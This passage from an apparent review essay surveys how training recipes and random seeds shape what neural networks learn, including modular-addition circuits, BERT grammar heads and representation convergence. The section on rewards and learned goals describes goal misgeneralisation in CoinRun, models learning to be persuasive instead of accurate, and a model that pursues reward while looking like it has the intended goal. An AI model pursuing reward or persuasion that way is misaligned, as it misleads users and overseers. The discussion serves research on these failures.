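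When 90% of these hints favoured the English rule, most six-layer networks applied it to every test sentence. Some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule. Three-layer networks typically scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Having enough capacity to learn a rule made each network more consistent but increased the differences between networks.

The researchers found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion weights. They randomised its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, and trained each version on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near zero because they had not learned to answer with one of the options. At 10%, one cluster still scored near zero while another scored at least 25%, the score for guessing. When the questions made up more than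 20% of the data, all 80 versions scored around 25% or higher. The split did not appear in their loss on the training text, which formed a single smooth cluster.

This may explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If the chance of learning a skill is 30% at one size and 70% at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and might conclude that only the larger model can learn the skill. Zhao and colleagues did find minimum sizes for some skills. One-layer networks, for example, never learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data. But above the minimum, the recipe determined a probability of success that rose gradually with size, and the seed determined whether a given run succeeded.

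Small networks and partly randomised ones may exaggerate the effect, and evidence from ordinary pretraining is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark scores varied greatly, even when the data came in the same order, but the loss on Wikipedia text was fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether it helps to train a model on strings of brackets before ordinary text. Three seeds had almost the same average score on a set of tasks (54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%) but differed by 1.6 points on a grammar test. Depending on the seed, training on brackets first changed the grammar score by anything from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

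### When language models come to agree

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of repeated runs, with ten training runs of the Pythia language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was very consistent overall. Only two of the 50 runs ended with unusual accuracy for their size, and both had spikes in their loss.

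The copies agreed less on individual questions. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two copies agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, $p_e$ is 25%, so this would mean that two copies chose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models this small often guess, which limits how much they can agree.

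Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten copies of each size through training. They measured the divergence between the copies' predictions for the next token and found four phases:

- Until about step 16, the copies agree fairly well, because they all give every token about the same probability.
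- From step 16 to step 256, they rapidly become more alike as they learn how common each token is, regardless of context.
- From step 256 to about step 2,000, they move apart again as they begin to use context, each in its own way.
- After that, they slowly become more alike. This phase begins at about the time when induction heads form.

The loss fell throughout, even while the copies moved apart, so networks can get closer to the true frequencies while getting further from one another. At the minimum of the loss, they would all make the same predictions. This fits the finding that larger models, which get closer to the minimum, reconverged faster. The smallest models never reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

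Copies agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they agreed less after training than before it. These results come from 4,662 tokens of English text. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the largest commercial models, which developers rarely train more than once.

Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, found nearly the same pattern in a grammatical preference, the choice between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". The preferences of copies of the Pythia models matched closely after half a billion to a billion tokens, then less closely. In larger models, they later converged again.

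### Do networks approach a shared representation?

Two networks with identical predictions can still represent their inputs differently. Suppose that a network converts its input into a list of numbers $h$ and multiplies the list by output weights $W$. For any invertible matrix $V$,

$$W h = (W V^{-1})(V h)$$

so a second network with the list $Vh$ and the output weights $WV^{-1}$ has the same outputs and therefore the same loss. For example, $V$ might double the first number, and the output weights would then halve its effect. The distances between inputs would change, but the predictions would not.

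Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, proved for a simple linear network that more data does not remove this freedom. Under an idealised form of gradient descent, the starting weights determine how $V$ stretches the representation. With weight decay, all the best solutions have the same distances between representations, so they can differ only by a rotation or reflection. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small transformers, where directions that represented the same feature differed between seeds but matched after a suitable rotation.

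In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) expect a much broader convergence. They propose that as networks grow and learn from more varied data, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data. A representation that works for many tasks has to satisfy many constraints, so there are fewer candidates. A larger network is also more likely to be able to express the best of them.

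Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten images that the vision model placed nearest to the image and the ten captions that the language model placed nearest to the caption, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest was only about 0.16, or one to two shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01.

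Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Some scores that compare all the distances at once rise automatically with the number of units in a layer, even for unrelated networks. If researchers report the best match between any two layers, networks with more layers also have more chances of a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image, recomputed the best match, and counted only similarity above that level.

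The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure of overall geometry. On a measure of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that networks increasingly agree on which things are similar, but not on how far apart things are.

Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can hide a trend, because the chance level of the best match is highest for layers that use many dimensions. In one family of language models, the correction turned a clear rise in similarity with size (0.68) into a fall (−0.85). When they compared layers chosen in advance, the trend kept its original direction, so they consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

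How much the models' neighbours overlap also depends on the test. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap collapses on much larger collections of images. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a stricter comparison, since the ten nearest of a million images are much closer together than the ten nearest of a thousand. So far the evidence supports a modest convergence on which things are similar. These models differ in much more than their random seeds, so the convergence probably reflects regularities in the world that both images and captions describe.

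### Circuits across seeds

Some properties of circuits are consistent across random seeds. Aoyama and colleagues repeated part of their study of induction heads with three seeds. In a typical setting, the heads appeared after about 3,200 training steps, with a standard deviation between seeds of only about 7%.

The circuit a network learns can vary between runs, as can the time at which it forms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes several thousand runs of a three-layer transformer with one head in each layer. Three induction circuits could solve its task, and the starting weights determined which one the network learned. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), networks that learned to match brackets usually relied on attention in the second layer, but one relied on the first layer and was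 about as accurate. Networks trained on modular addition can also learn different algorithms.

Differences between training runs matter when people use a circuit to learn about the world. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A circuit in that model may not reveal anything about the disease unless it reappears in copies trained from other starting weights.

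### Rewards and learned goals

The most worrying differences between networks would be in their goals. Here, a goal is any outcome that a system's behaviour keeps bringing about when circumstances change, whether or not the system experiences wanting it.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward for reaching it. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and running to the end earn the same reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

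This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended outcome. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only reaching the coin. But no training level distinguished the two goals, so more training on those levels could not have corrected the agent. When the researchers put the coin at a random position in a small percentage of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

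Human feedback can leave a similar ambiguity. Raters who can't check an answer may reward a convincing false answer as highly as a true one. A language model trained on their judgements might learn to be accurate or to be persuasive, and its rewards would be the same either way.

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people too readily assume that a system trained with reward will want reward. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each weight changes by

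$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, R\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial w}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the chosen action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward that followed. The reward scales the change in the weights, and the agent need not receive it as an input at all. Reward therefore strengthens whatever computations led to the action. In CoinRun, these might include a computation that detects coins, one that favours moving right, or both.

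Turner's argument shows that we can't infer from the reward function what the trained system will pursue, but it doesn't rule out a system that pursues reward. A model that has information about how its training works could do well by aiming for a high score, and its behaviour in training might look just like that of a model with the intended goal.

One reply is that the rest of the training recipe could determine which goal a network learns when the reward fits several. In CoinRun, moving right is useful in almost every frame, while the coin is small and only appears near the end. A learner with a bias towards simple and frequently useful rules would probably learn to move right first. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) had already discussed how such biases might affect which objective a network acquires. If researchers understood inductive biases well enough, they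 could predict the learned goal before training, or change the recipe to get a different one.

Some evidence suggests that knowing how a network was trained will sometimes give only the probability of what it learned. Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find an object in a maze, then offered them a choice between an object of the same colour and one of the same shape. The agents mostly detected the object through one arbitrary colour channel of the image, and retraining with a different random seed could change an agent's preference. Even a perfect theory of inductive bias would then give only the probability that a particular agent would prefer colour or shape, unless it also accounted for the effects of the starting weights.

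To find out what an agent learned, researchers can test it in situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. They can also examine the network's internals. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels in a maze-solving network that tracked the location of its target, a piece of cheese, and they could partly redirect the agent by changing the activity of those channels. Behavioural tests require someone to think of the right situation in advance, which is much harder for a language model than for a game with one coin. This is one reason researchers have practised looking for hidden objectives in language models.

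### What recurs and what must be examined

These experiments suggest that training-level explanations cover only what recurs across runs with the same recipe, and that the rest must be found by examining the particular network. What recurs may be a definite result, such as BERT's failure on passive sentences, or a probability, such as the share of networks that learn the English rule for questions. Each property has to be checked separately, because a network's average accuracy can be predictable even when its response to an unusual sentence isn't.

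Simon and colleagues accept a limit of this kind for their proposed theory of deep learning, which aims mainly at coarse statistics. They compare a theory that described everything to a map as large as the world. Biderman and colleagues add that researchers who average over seeds have decided to treat the differences between runs as noise. That is sensible for comparing training methods, but less so for a company deciding whether to release the one expensive model it has trained, because it needs to know what that model learned.

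Neuroscientists face a harder version of this problem because they cannot repeat a brain's development under the same conditions to see what would change by chance. They can compare individuals, and some features, such as the fly's T4 cells, appear in all of them. People also arrive at similar grammars despite hearing different sentences as children, as McCoy and colleagues point out. Something in human learning must therefore constrain the result more tightly than BERT's training did. But when two people differ, their genes, experiences and chance events during development usually differ too, and even identical twins have different experiences.

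## Deriving circuits from training

Someone who understood training well enough could work out a network's circuits from its objective, architecture and learning rule, without examining the network. Researchers have come closest to this with modular addition, in which the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number. If that number is 113, then 100 + 20 = 7.

### The circuit for modular addition

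In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised these within about 1,400 passes through the training data but did badly on the held-out sums. After roughly 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the held-out sums rose to almost 100%. This late, sudden generalisation is called grokking.

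The researchers then worked out from the weights how the network adds. It represents each number as a point on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ lies at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. If two numbers lie at the angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the attention heads and the feed-forward block combine them using the identity

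$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

and the matching identity for the sine. Finally, the network scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. With $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With $k = 35$, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its loss rose considerably when the researchers removed any one of them from its output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else. Networks trained from four other random seeds used the same method with three or four frequencies each, most of them different.

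The circuit began to form long before the jump in accuracy. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network relied increasingly on these frequencies for the sums it had already memorised. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Without weight decay or similar regularisation, the networks never generalised.

### Adding on a five-hour clock

The method is easy to check by hand with a modulus of 5. On the circle with frequency 1, each hour takes up 72 degrees, so 3 lies at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is 144 after a full turn, and 144 degrees is the position of 2. This is correct, since 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The possible answers get these scores:

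| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.69 higher than the best wrong one. Doubling its strength would increase the lead to 1.38, but using both frequencies at normal strength gives a lead of 2.5.

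### Deriving the waves

The circuit explains how the network adds but not why training produces waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the waves for a simpler network. The margin is the smallest lead, across all sums, that the right answer has over the best wrong answer. A network that gets every sum right can still lower its loss by increasing its margin, most easily by making all its weights larger. A penalty on large weights limits this. Colin Wei and colleagues had proved that, as the penalty approaches zero, the margin of the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest possible for its weight size.

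Morwani and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer and no attention. Each hidden neuron looks up one number for $a$ and another for $b$, adds them, squares the result, and multiplies it by a weight for each possible answer:

$$(u_a + v_b)^2 \, w_c$$

Squaring the sum creates the product $2u_a v_b$, which provides the multiplication that the identity requires.

Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves. If $\hat u(j)$ is the strength of frequency $j$ in the list $u$, and likewise for $v$ and $w$, the neuron's average contribution to the right answer's lead is

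$$\frac{2}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{j \ne 0} \hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j)$$

where $p$ is the modulus. Each term multiplies three strengths at one frequency, while the limit on weight size applies to the sum of their squares. If a frequency gets a fraction $s$ of the neuron's budget, each of its three strengths is proportional to $\sqrt{s}$ and their product to $s^{3/2}$. Dividing the budget equally between two frequencies therefore achieves only $2 \times (1/2)^{3/2}$, or 71%, of what a single frequency would. The best neuron puts everything into one frequency.

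The network as a whole needs all the frequencies, because its margin depends on the closest wrong answer. Morwani and colleagues measure weight size by adding up the cubes of the neurons' lengths, and a neuron's output also grows with the cube of its length. On the five-hour clock, doubling the output of one frequency therefore takes the same weight size as using two frequencies, but using two gives the correct answer a larger lead over the closest wrong one. Morwani and colleagues proved that every network with the maximum margin uses all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies.

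This argument derives internal structure from a training recipe, and the trained networks matched it closely. Accuracy alone can't explain why the networks learn this pattern, because other weights could solve every sum without it. The margin can explain it, because those weights would have a smaller one. The method correctly described networks trained on two other kinds of task, including combining permutations.

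However, the proof requires squared activations, at least $4(p-1)$ hidden neurons and an unusual measure of weight size. It also requires training on every possible sum, so it can't explain how Nanda's network generalised from 30% of them. When Morwani and colleagues used a more common activation function and penalty, the strongest frequency typically made up about 90% of a neuron's input pattern instead of nearly all of it. They also knew which circuit to look for, because Nanda and colleagues had published it ten months earlier.

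### The clock and the pizza

For a modulus of 113, the theorem requires 56 frequencies, but Nanda's transformers used between three and five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same contrast in earlier work, where one-layer networks without attention learned about half as many frequencies as the modulus and transformers learned far fewer.

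Transformers can also combine the waves differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "clock" to the method Nanda found, because it adds angles. Some of their networks, trained with a modulus of 59, instead took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, a method they call the "pizza".

On the five-hour clock, three pairs add up to 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies at 72 degrees, on the circle itself. For 0 + 2 it is in the same direction but only 0.31 of the way out from the centre. For 3 + 4 it is on the opposite side, at 252 degrees and 0.81 of the way out. All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer from the line, and its score for the answer $c$ is approximately

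$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when two numbers are almost opposite each other, as 1 and 7 are on an ordinary clock. Networks compensate by using several circles. With frequency 2, for example, the distance for 0 + 2 rises to 0.81.

This factor also let the researchers tell the methods apart, because the clock's scores don't depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$. In a network whose attention they had held constant, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

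The clock algorithm must multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary feed-forward units compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied attention from constant (weakest) to fully learned (strongest). Networks with weak attention usually learned the pizza, and those with strong attention usually learned the clock. The transition was fairly sharp and required stronger attention in wider networks. All the networks in this comparison answered every test sum correctly.

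Many networks used neither method. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers represented numbers as circles, and for those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. The table compares what the theorem determines with what happens in transformers:

| | Network in the theorem | Trained transformers |
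|---|---|---|
| Pattern of the weights | One frequency per neuron | Waves in some networks, other patterns in many |
| Frequencies used, if the modulus is 113 | All 56 | Three to five in Nanda's runs |
| Which neuron uses which frequency | Left open | Varies |
| How the network combines the numbers | Squared sums | Clock, pizza or another method |
| When the circuit forms | Left open | Varies with the seed |

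Waves also appear in quite different networks. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities. A general preference for waves therefore seems plausible, but researchers still have to examine each transformer to find out how it adds.

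### Grammar in BERT

Researchers have made less progress deriving circuits for language, but they have tested whether a structure they had already found is needed during training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads come to follow grammatical relations. In "The keys to the cabinet are", one head might attend from the verb "are" to its subject, "keys".

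In all three of their ordinary training runs, this structure appeared within a brief window as the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, the models began to improve quickly at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The order suggests that the structure made the ability possible, but both could have had another cause. The researchers therefore added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{hidden words}} + \lambda \sum \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

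Here $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically linked words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention, and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the models had these average results:

| Attention between linked words | Loss on hidden words | Language tasks after further training | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% |
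| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% |

The permanent penalty prevented the usual burst of grammatical improvement, which is good evidence that the structure contributes to it. These models still scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have handled some of the grammar another way. The penalty also discouraged attention to some of the most informative words in a sentence, so lost information may have caused part of the damage, rather than the absence of specialised heads.

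Rewarding the structure helped early in training but did harm later, and it didn't improve grammar. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes with another useful strategy. When they penalised it, the loss started dropping earlier, at around step 6,000, which suggests that the models were learning something else. A short penalty gave a small advantage that was no longer significant after longer training. If the penalty lasted too long, the models never showed the usual sharp rise in grammatical attention, even after the penalty was lifted. The worst time to lift the penalty was midway through the transition to the alternative strategy.

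Studying only the finished networks would have been misleading. Among ordinary models with different random seeds, those with more grammatical attention were no better at language, so a researcher might have dismissed this attention as irrelevant. Disabling the heads in a finished network could instead make them seem too important. The rest of the network has adapted to their output, so performance might fall even if the model could have learned grammar equally well without them. Neither approach would have revealed the competing strategy.

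### Following circuits through training

Studying structures as they form is often called developmental interpretability. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looking for circuits in Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an automatic method searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. One task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are".

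They most closely examined another task, completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the circuit for this task, some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary" to the output or makes "John" less likely.

Individual heads changed function during training. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at about 30 billion. Another head, which supplied the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", stopped doing so late in training, just as a different head started. Yet the overall procedure for finding "Mary" remained stable once it had formed, and was similar in models of different sizes. This fits the idea that a training recipe can determine a procedure without determining which heads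 carry it out.

The timing was also similar across model sizes. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name-copying heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. All the Pythia models learned from the same data, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills their data requires most often. If so, one could predict the order in which circuits form by counting how often the text requires them, but they didn't test this.

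Following a known circuit still requires someone to have found it. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for new skills in the loss itself. Many sudden improvements at different times can add up to a smooth curve, so they split each change in the loss by training example and by direction of movement in the weights. To a first approximation, the change for an example $x$ is

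$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle \, \langle b, \Delta w\rangle$$

where each $b$ is one direction and $\Delta w$ is the latest change in the weights. They also add a correction for curvature, and then group the examples that improve at the same time along the same direction.

They tested this on a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but could not isolate carrying, since only 51% of the examples in the best group involved a carry. With the split loss, that share rose to 97%.

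In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups of examples that shared grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose the final labels by looking at examples, so some labels may make a skill seem neater than it is. A group shows what the model learned and which direction in the weights was involved, but not the steps of the computation.

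### How much room a solution has

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a more general account of why training might favour one algorithm over another. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights around it. Consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume they occupy. The coefficient measures how quickly this volume shrinks when the tolerance is halved:

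$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

In the earlier example with two weights, every point on the line $2a + b = 5$ had zero loss. The settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip around that line with a width proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Halving $\epsilon$ divides the width by $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If a second training example fixed both weights, the strip would become an ellipse with an area proportional to $\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ would be 1. A low coefficient therefore means many changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

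Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, based on how well it fits the data. If two solutions fit $n$ examples equally well, the region around the one with the lower coefficient is more probable by a factor of roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between their coefficients. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 1, the factor is about 1,000.

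But gradient descent doesn't sample from these probabilities. Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge in *Patterning* that the link between the two is a hypothesis with some supporting evidence. In the two-weight example, the coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on the line, so it can't explain why gradient descent and the sign method stopped at different points.

### Choosing data to produce a circuit

Wang and Murfet use this theory to reverse the usual aim of interpretability. They start with the internal structure they want and work out which training data would produce it, which they call patterning. Suppose that $\mu$ is a list of measurements of a network's internal structure and $h$ describes how heavily training weights different kinds of example. For small changes,

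$$d\mu = \chi \, dh, \qquad \text{so they choose} \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu$$

The matrix $\chi$ contains the sensitivity of each measurement to each kind of example, and $\chi^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse. Slightly varying the weights of trained networks gives estimates of the sensitivities without a new training run for every example.

They first tried this on the induction circuit in a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights. They used the sensitivities to identify tokens associated with the circuit, many of them in repeated phrases. When training ignored these tokens, almost no induction heads formed. When training counted them four times, the heads formed sooner, and the networks often had three instead of the usual one or two. Aoyama and colleagues had already shown that induction heads depend on repetition, so the direction of this effect is unsurprising. But Wang and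 Murfet found the relevant tokens by measuring a network instead of choosing a statistic of the text in advance.

Their other experiment is a stronger test. Transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or merely by counting. The researchers trained 100 networks on the original data and 100 on each of two altered versions, then tested them on the missing kind of string:

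| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| With added strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets | 0.4% |
| With added strings that have nearly equal numbers of each bracket | 50% |

The counting and nesting rules both reject all the added strings, so these strings gave no direct evidence about which rule was right. But the first set led all 100 networks to learn the counting rule, and the second increased the number that learned the nesting rule. The first result closely matched the theory, because the added strings raised the learning coefficient of the nesting solution and barely changed that of the counting solution.

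The second result matched the intended outcome but not the predicted mechanism. Those strings should have raised the coefficient of counting, but they lowered both coefficients, nesting's much more than counting's. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for an approximation based on small changes. They also needed trained networks that used each rule before they could choose the data, so they did not derive either algorithm from the recipe alone.

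### Larger models

None of these methods comes close to deriving the circuits of a large language model. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complicated ways the ingredients of training interact. A simple statistic can predict the circle of months inside a large model, but this is a prediction of a shape rather than a circuit.

Computation and storage are further obstacles. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 training steps. Doing the same for the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, which trained for 143,000 steps, would mean evaluating 7,150 versions of it, and saving them all at two bytes per weight would take 40 terabytes. The method also needs directions of high curvature, which take a lot of computation to find. The researchers think that directions requiring less computation would work nearly as well, but that studies of larger models may still have to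 use fewer checkpoints and accept a weaker signal.

The work on Pythia studied much larger models, but it tracked circuits for simple tasks that researchers already understood instead of deriving the circuits from training. All of its models came from one family with the same data and similar designs, which may partly explain why the results were similar across models. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow more varied algorithms. Modular addition allows several algorithms even in a one-layer network.

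## Whether training-level and circuit explanations compete

ImageNet includes photographs of the tench, a freshwater fish that anglers often hold up for the camera. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge reported in 2019 that image classifiers recognise it partly by the anglers' fingers. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as a case of networks and people solving the same task in different ways. A researcher could ask several things about such a classifier:

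- How did it arrive at "tench" for this photograph? Some of its features respond to fingers, and their activity raises the score for "tench".
- Why do classifiers trained this way rely on fingers? Fingers appear in many of the training photographs of tench and in few of the others, so relying on them lowers the loss.
- What would change if the training changed? With more photographs of tench in water, a new classifier would probably rely less on fingers.

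A circuit explanation describes how a classifier computes its outputs, while a training-level explanation describes why it learned to compute them that way. Both can be true of the same classifier. Predicting what would have happened with a different objective, architecture or learning rule is harder, because the obvious answer may be wrong and the only sure test is to train another network.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

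Biologists make a similar distinction. In 1961 Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler in New Hampshire had started its flight south on the night of 25 August. The shorter days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air had just arrived. Mayr called these causes proximate. He called the evolutionary causes ultimate. Warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so natural selection favoured those that left in time. A physiologist could give the first explanation and an evolutionary biologist the second without disagreeing.

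The comparison with networks is imperfect because a warbler inherits the results of selection among its ancestors, whereas training changes the same network that researchers later examine. Training is in this respect more like the development of an individual. In 1963 the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen made finer distinctions, separating questions about a behaviour's mechanism, its survival value, its development in the individual and its evolutionary history. A training-level explanation can likewise be based on how a property helps meet the objective or on how it arose during training.

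In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) explain a property by what it is good for. They write that neuroscientists increasingly succeed in explaining how brains perform tasks, but less often ask why brains work the way they do. They train networks on a task that people perform and see whether the networks develop the same characteristics. For example, people are much worse at recognising faces upside down. Katharina Dobs and other colleagues found the same weakness in networks trained to tell faces apart, but not in networks trained to recognise objects. A network trained to tell cars apart was worse with upside-down cars. In an experiment that nobody could run on people, networks trained on upside-down faces did better with upside-down faces than with upright ones.

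This is good evidence that the weakness comes from practice at telling similar things apart in one orientation. But networks can also have properties that don't help with their task, and only their training history explains those.

### Leftovers of training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, uses the term "interpretability creationism" for explaining a trained network without considering how it developed. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, she argues that this makes it hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story, because some of what researchers find inside a network may be left over from an earlier stage of training, as the human tailbone is from evolution. Her example is a bird that feeds a cuckoo chick hatched in its nest. After Darwin, the bird appeared to have been tricked, but for centuries before that,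 Europeans had thought it was honoured to find the egg and fed the chick out of hospitality.

In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), an interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra gave the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one category, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers discouraged such neurons from forming during training, so a neuron's strong response to cats doesn't show that the network needs it to recognise them. Biderman and colleagues cite a later explanation that these neurons are a remnant of early training.

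Circuit researchers can reply that they test neurons as well as observing them, for example by switching them off. Saphra thinks this isn't enough. If switching off a neuron makes a model bad at French, the neuron may merely interact strongly with the parts that handle French. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a comparable case in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a brain region disrupts the birds' song, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself does. Tests on language models can also make an attention head seem less important than it is, because later parts of the model often compensate when the head is disabled.

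The cat neurons are less damaging to circuit analysis than they first appear. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues switched off individual neurons in finished networks and found that selectivity was a poor guide to importance, so testing the finished network was enough to raise doubts about whether such neurons matter. The experiments on training then showed that networks do better without these neurons, and the study of early training explained why they are there. Other selective neurons do matter. In 2020 David Bau and colleagues changed the behaviour of image networks by manipulating some of them.

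Training history was more decisive in Saphra's work with Juneja and others on the copies of BERT that formed separate clusters in different basins of the loss. They suspected that training runs had become trapped in these basins, but from the finished models alone, they couldn't rule out that one cluster contained slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. Earlier checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster.

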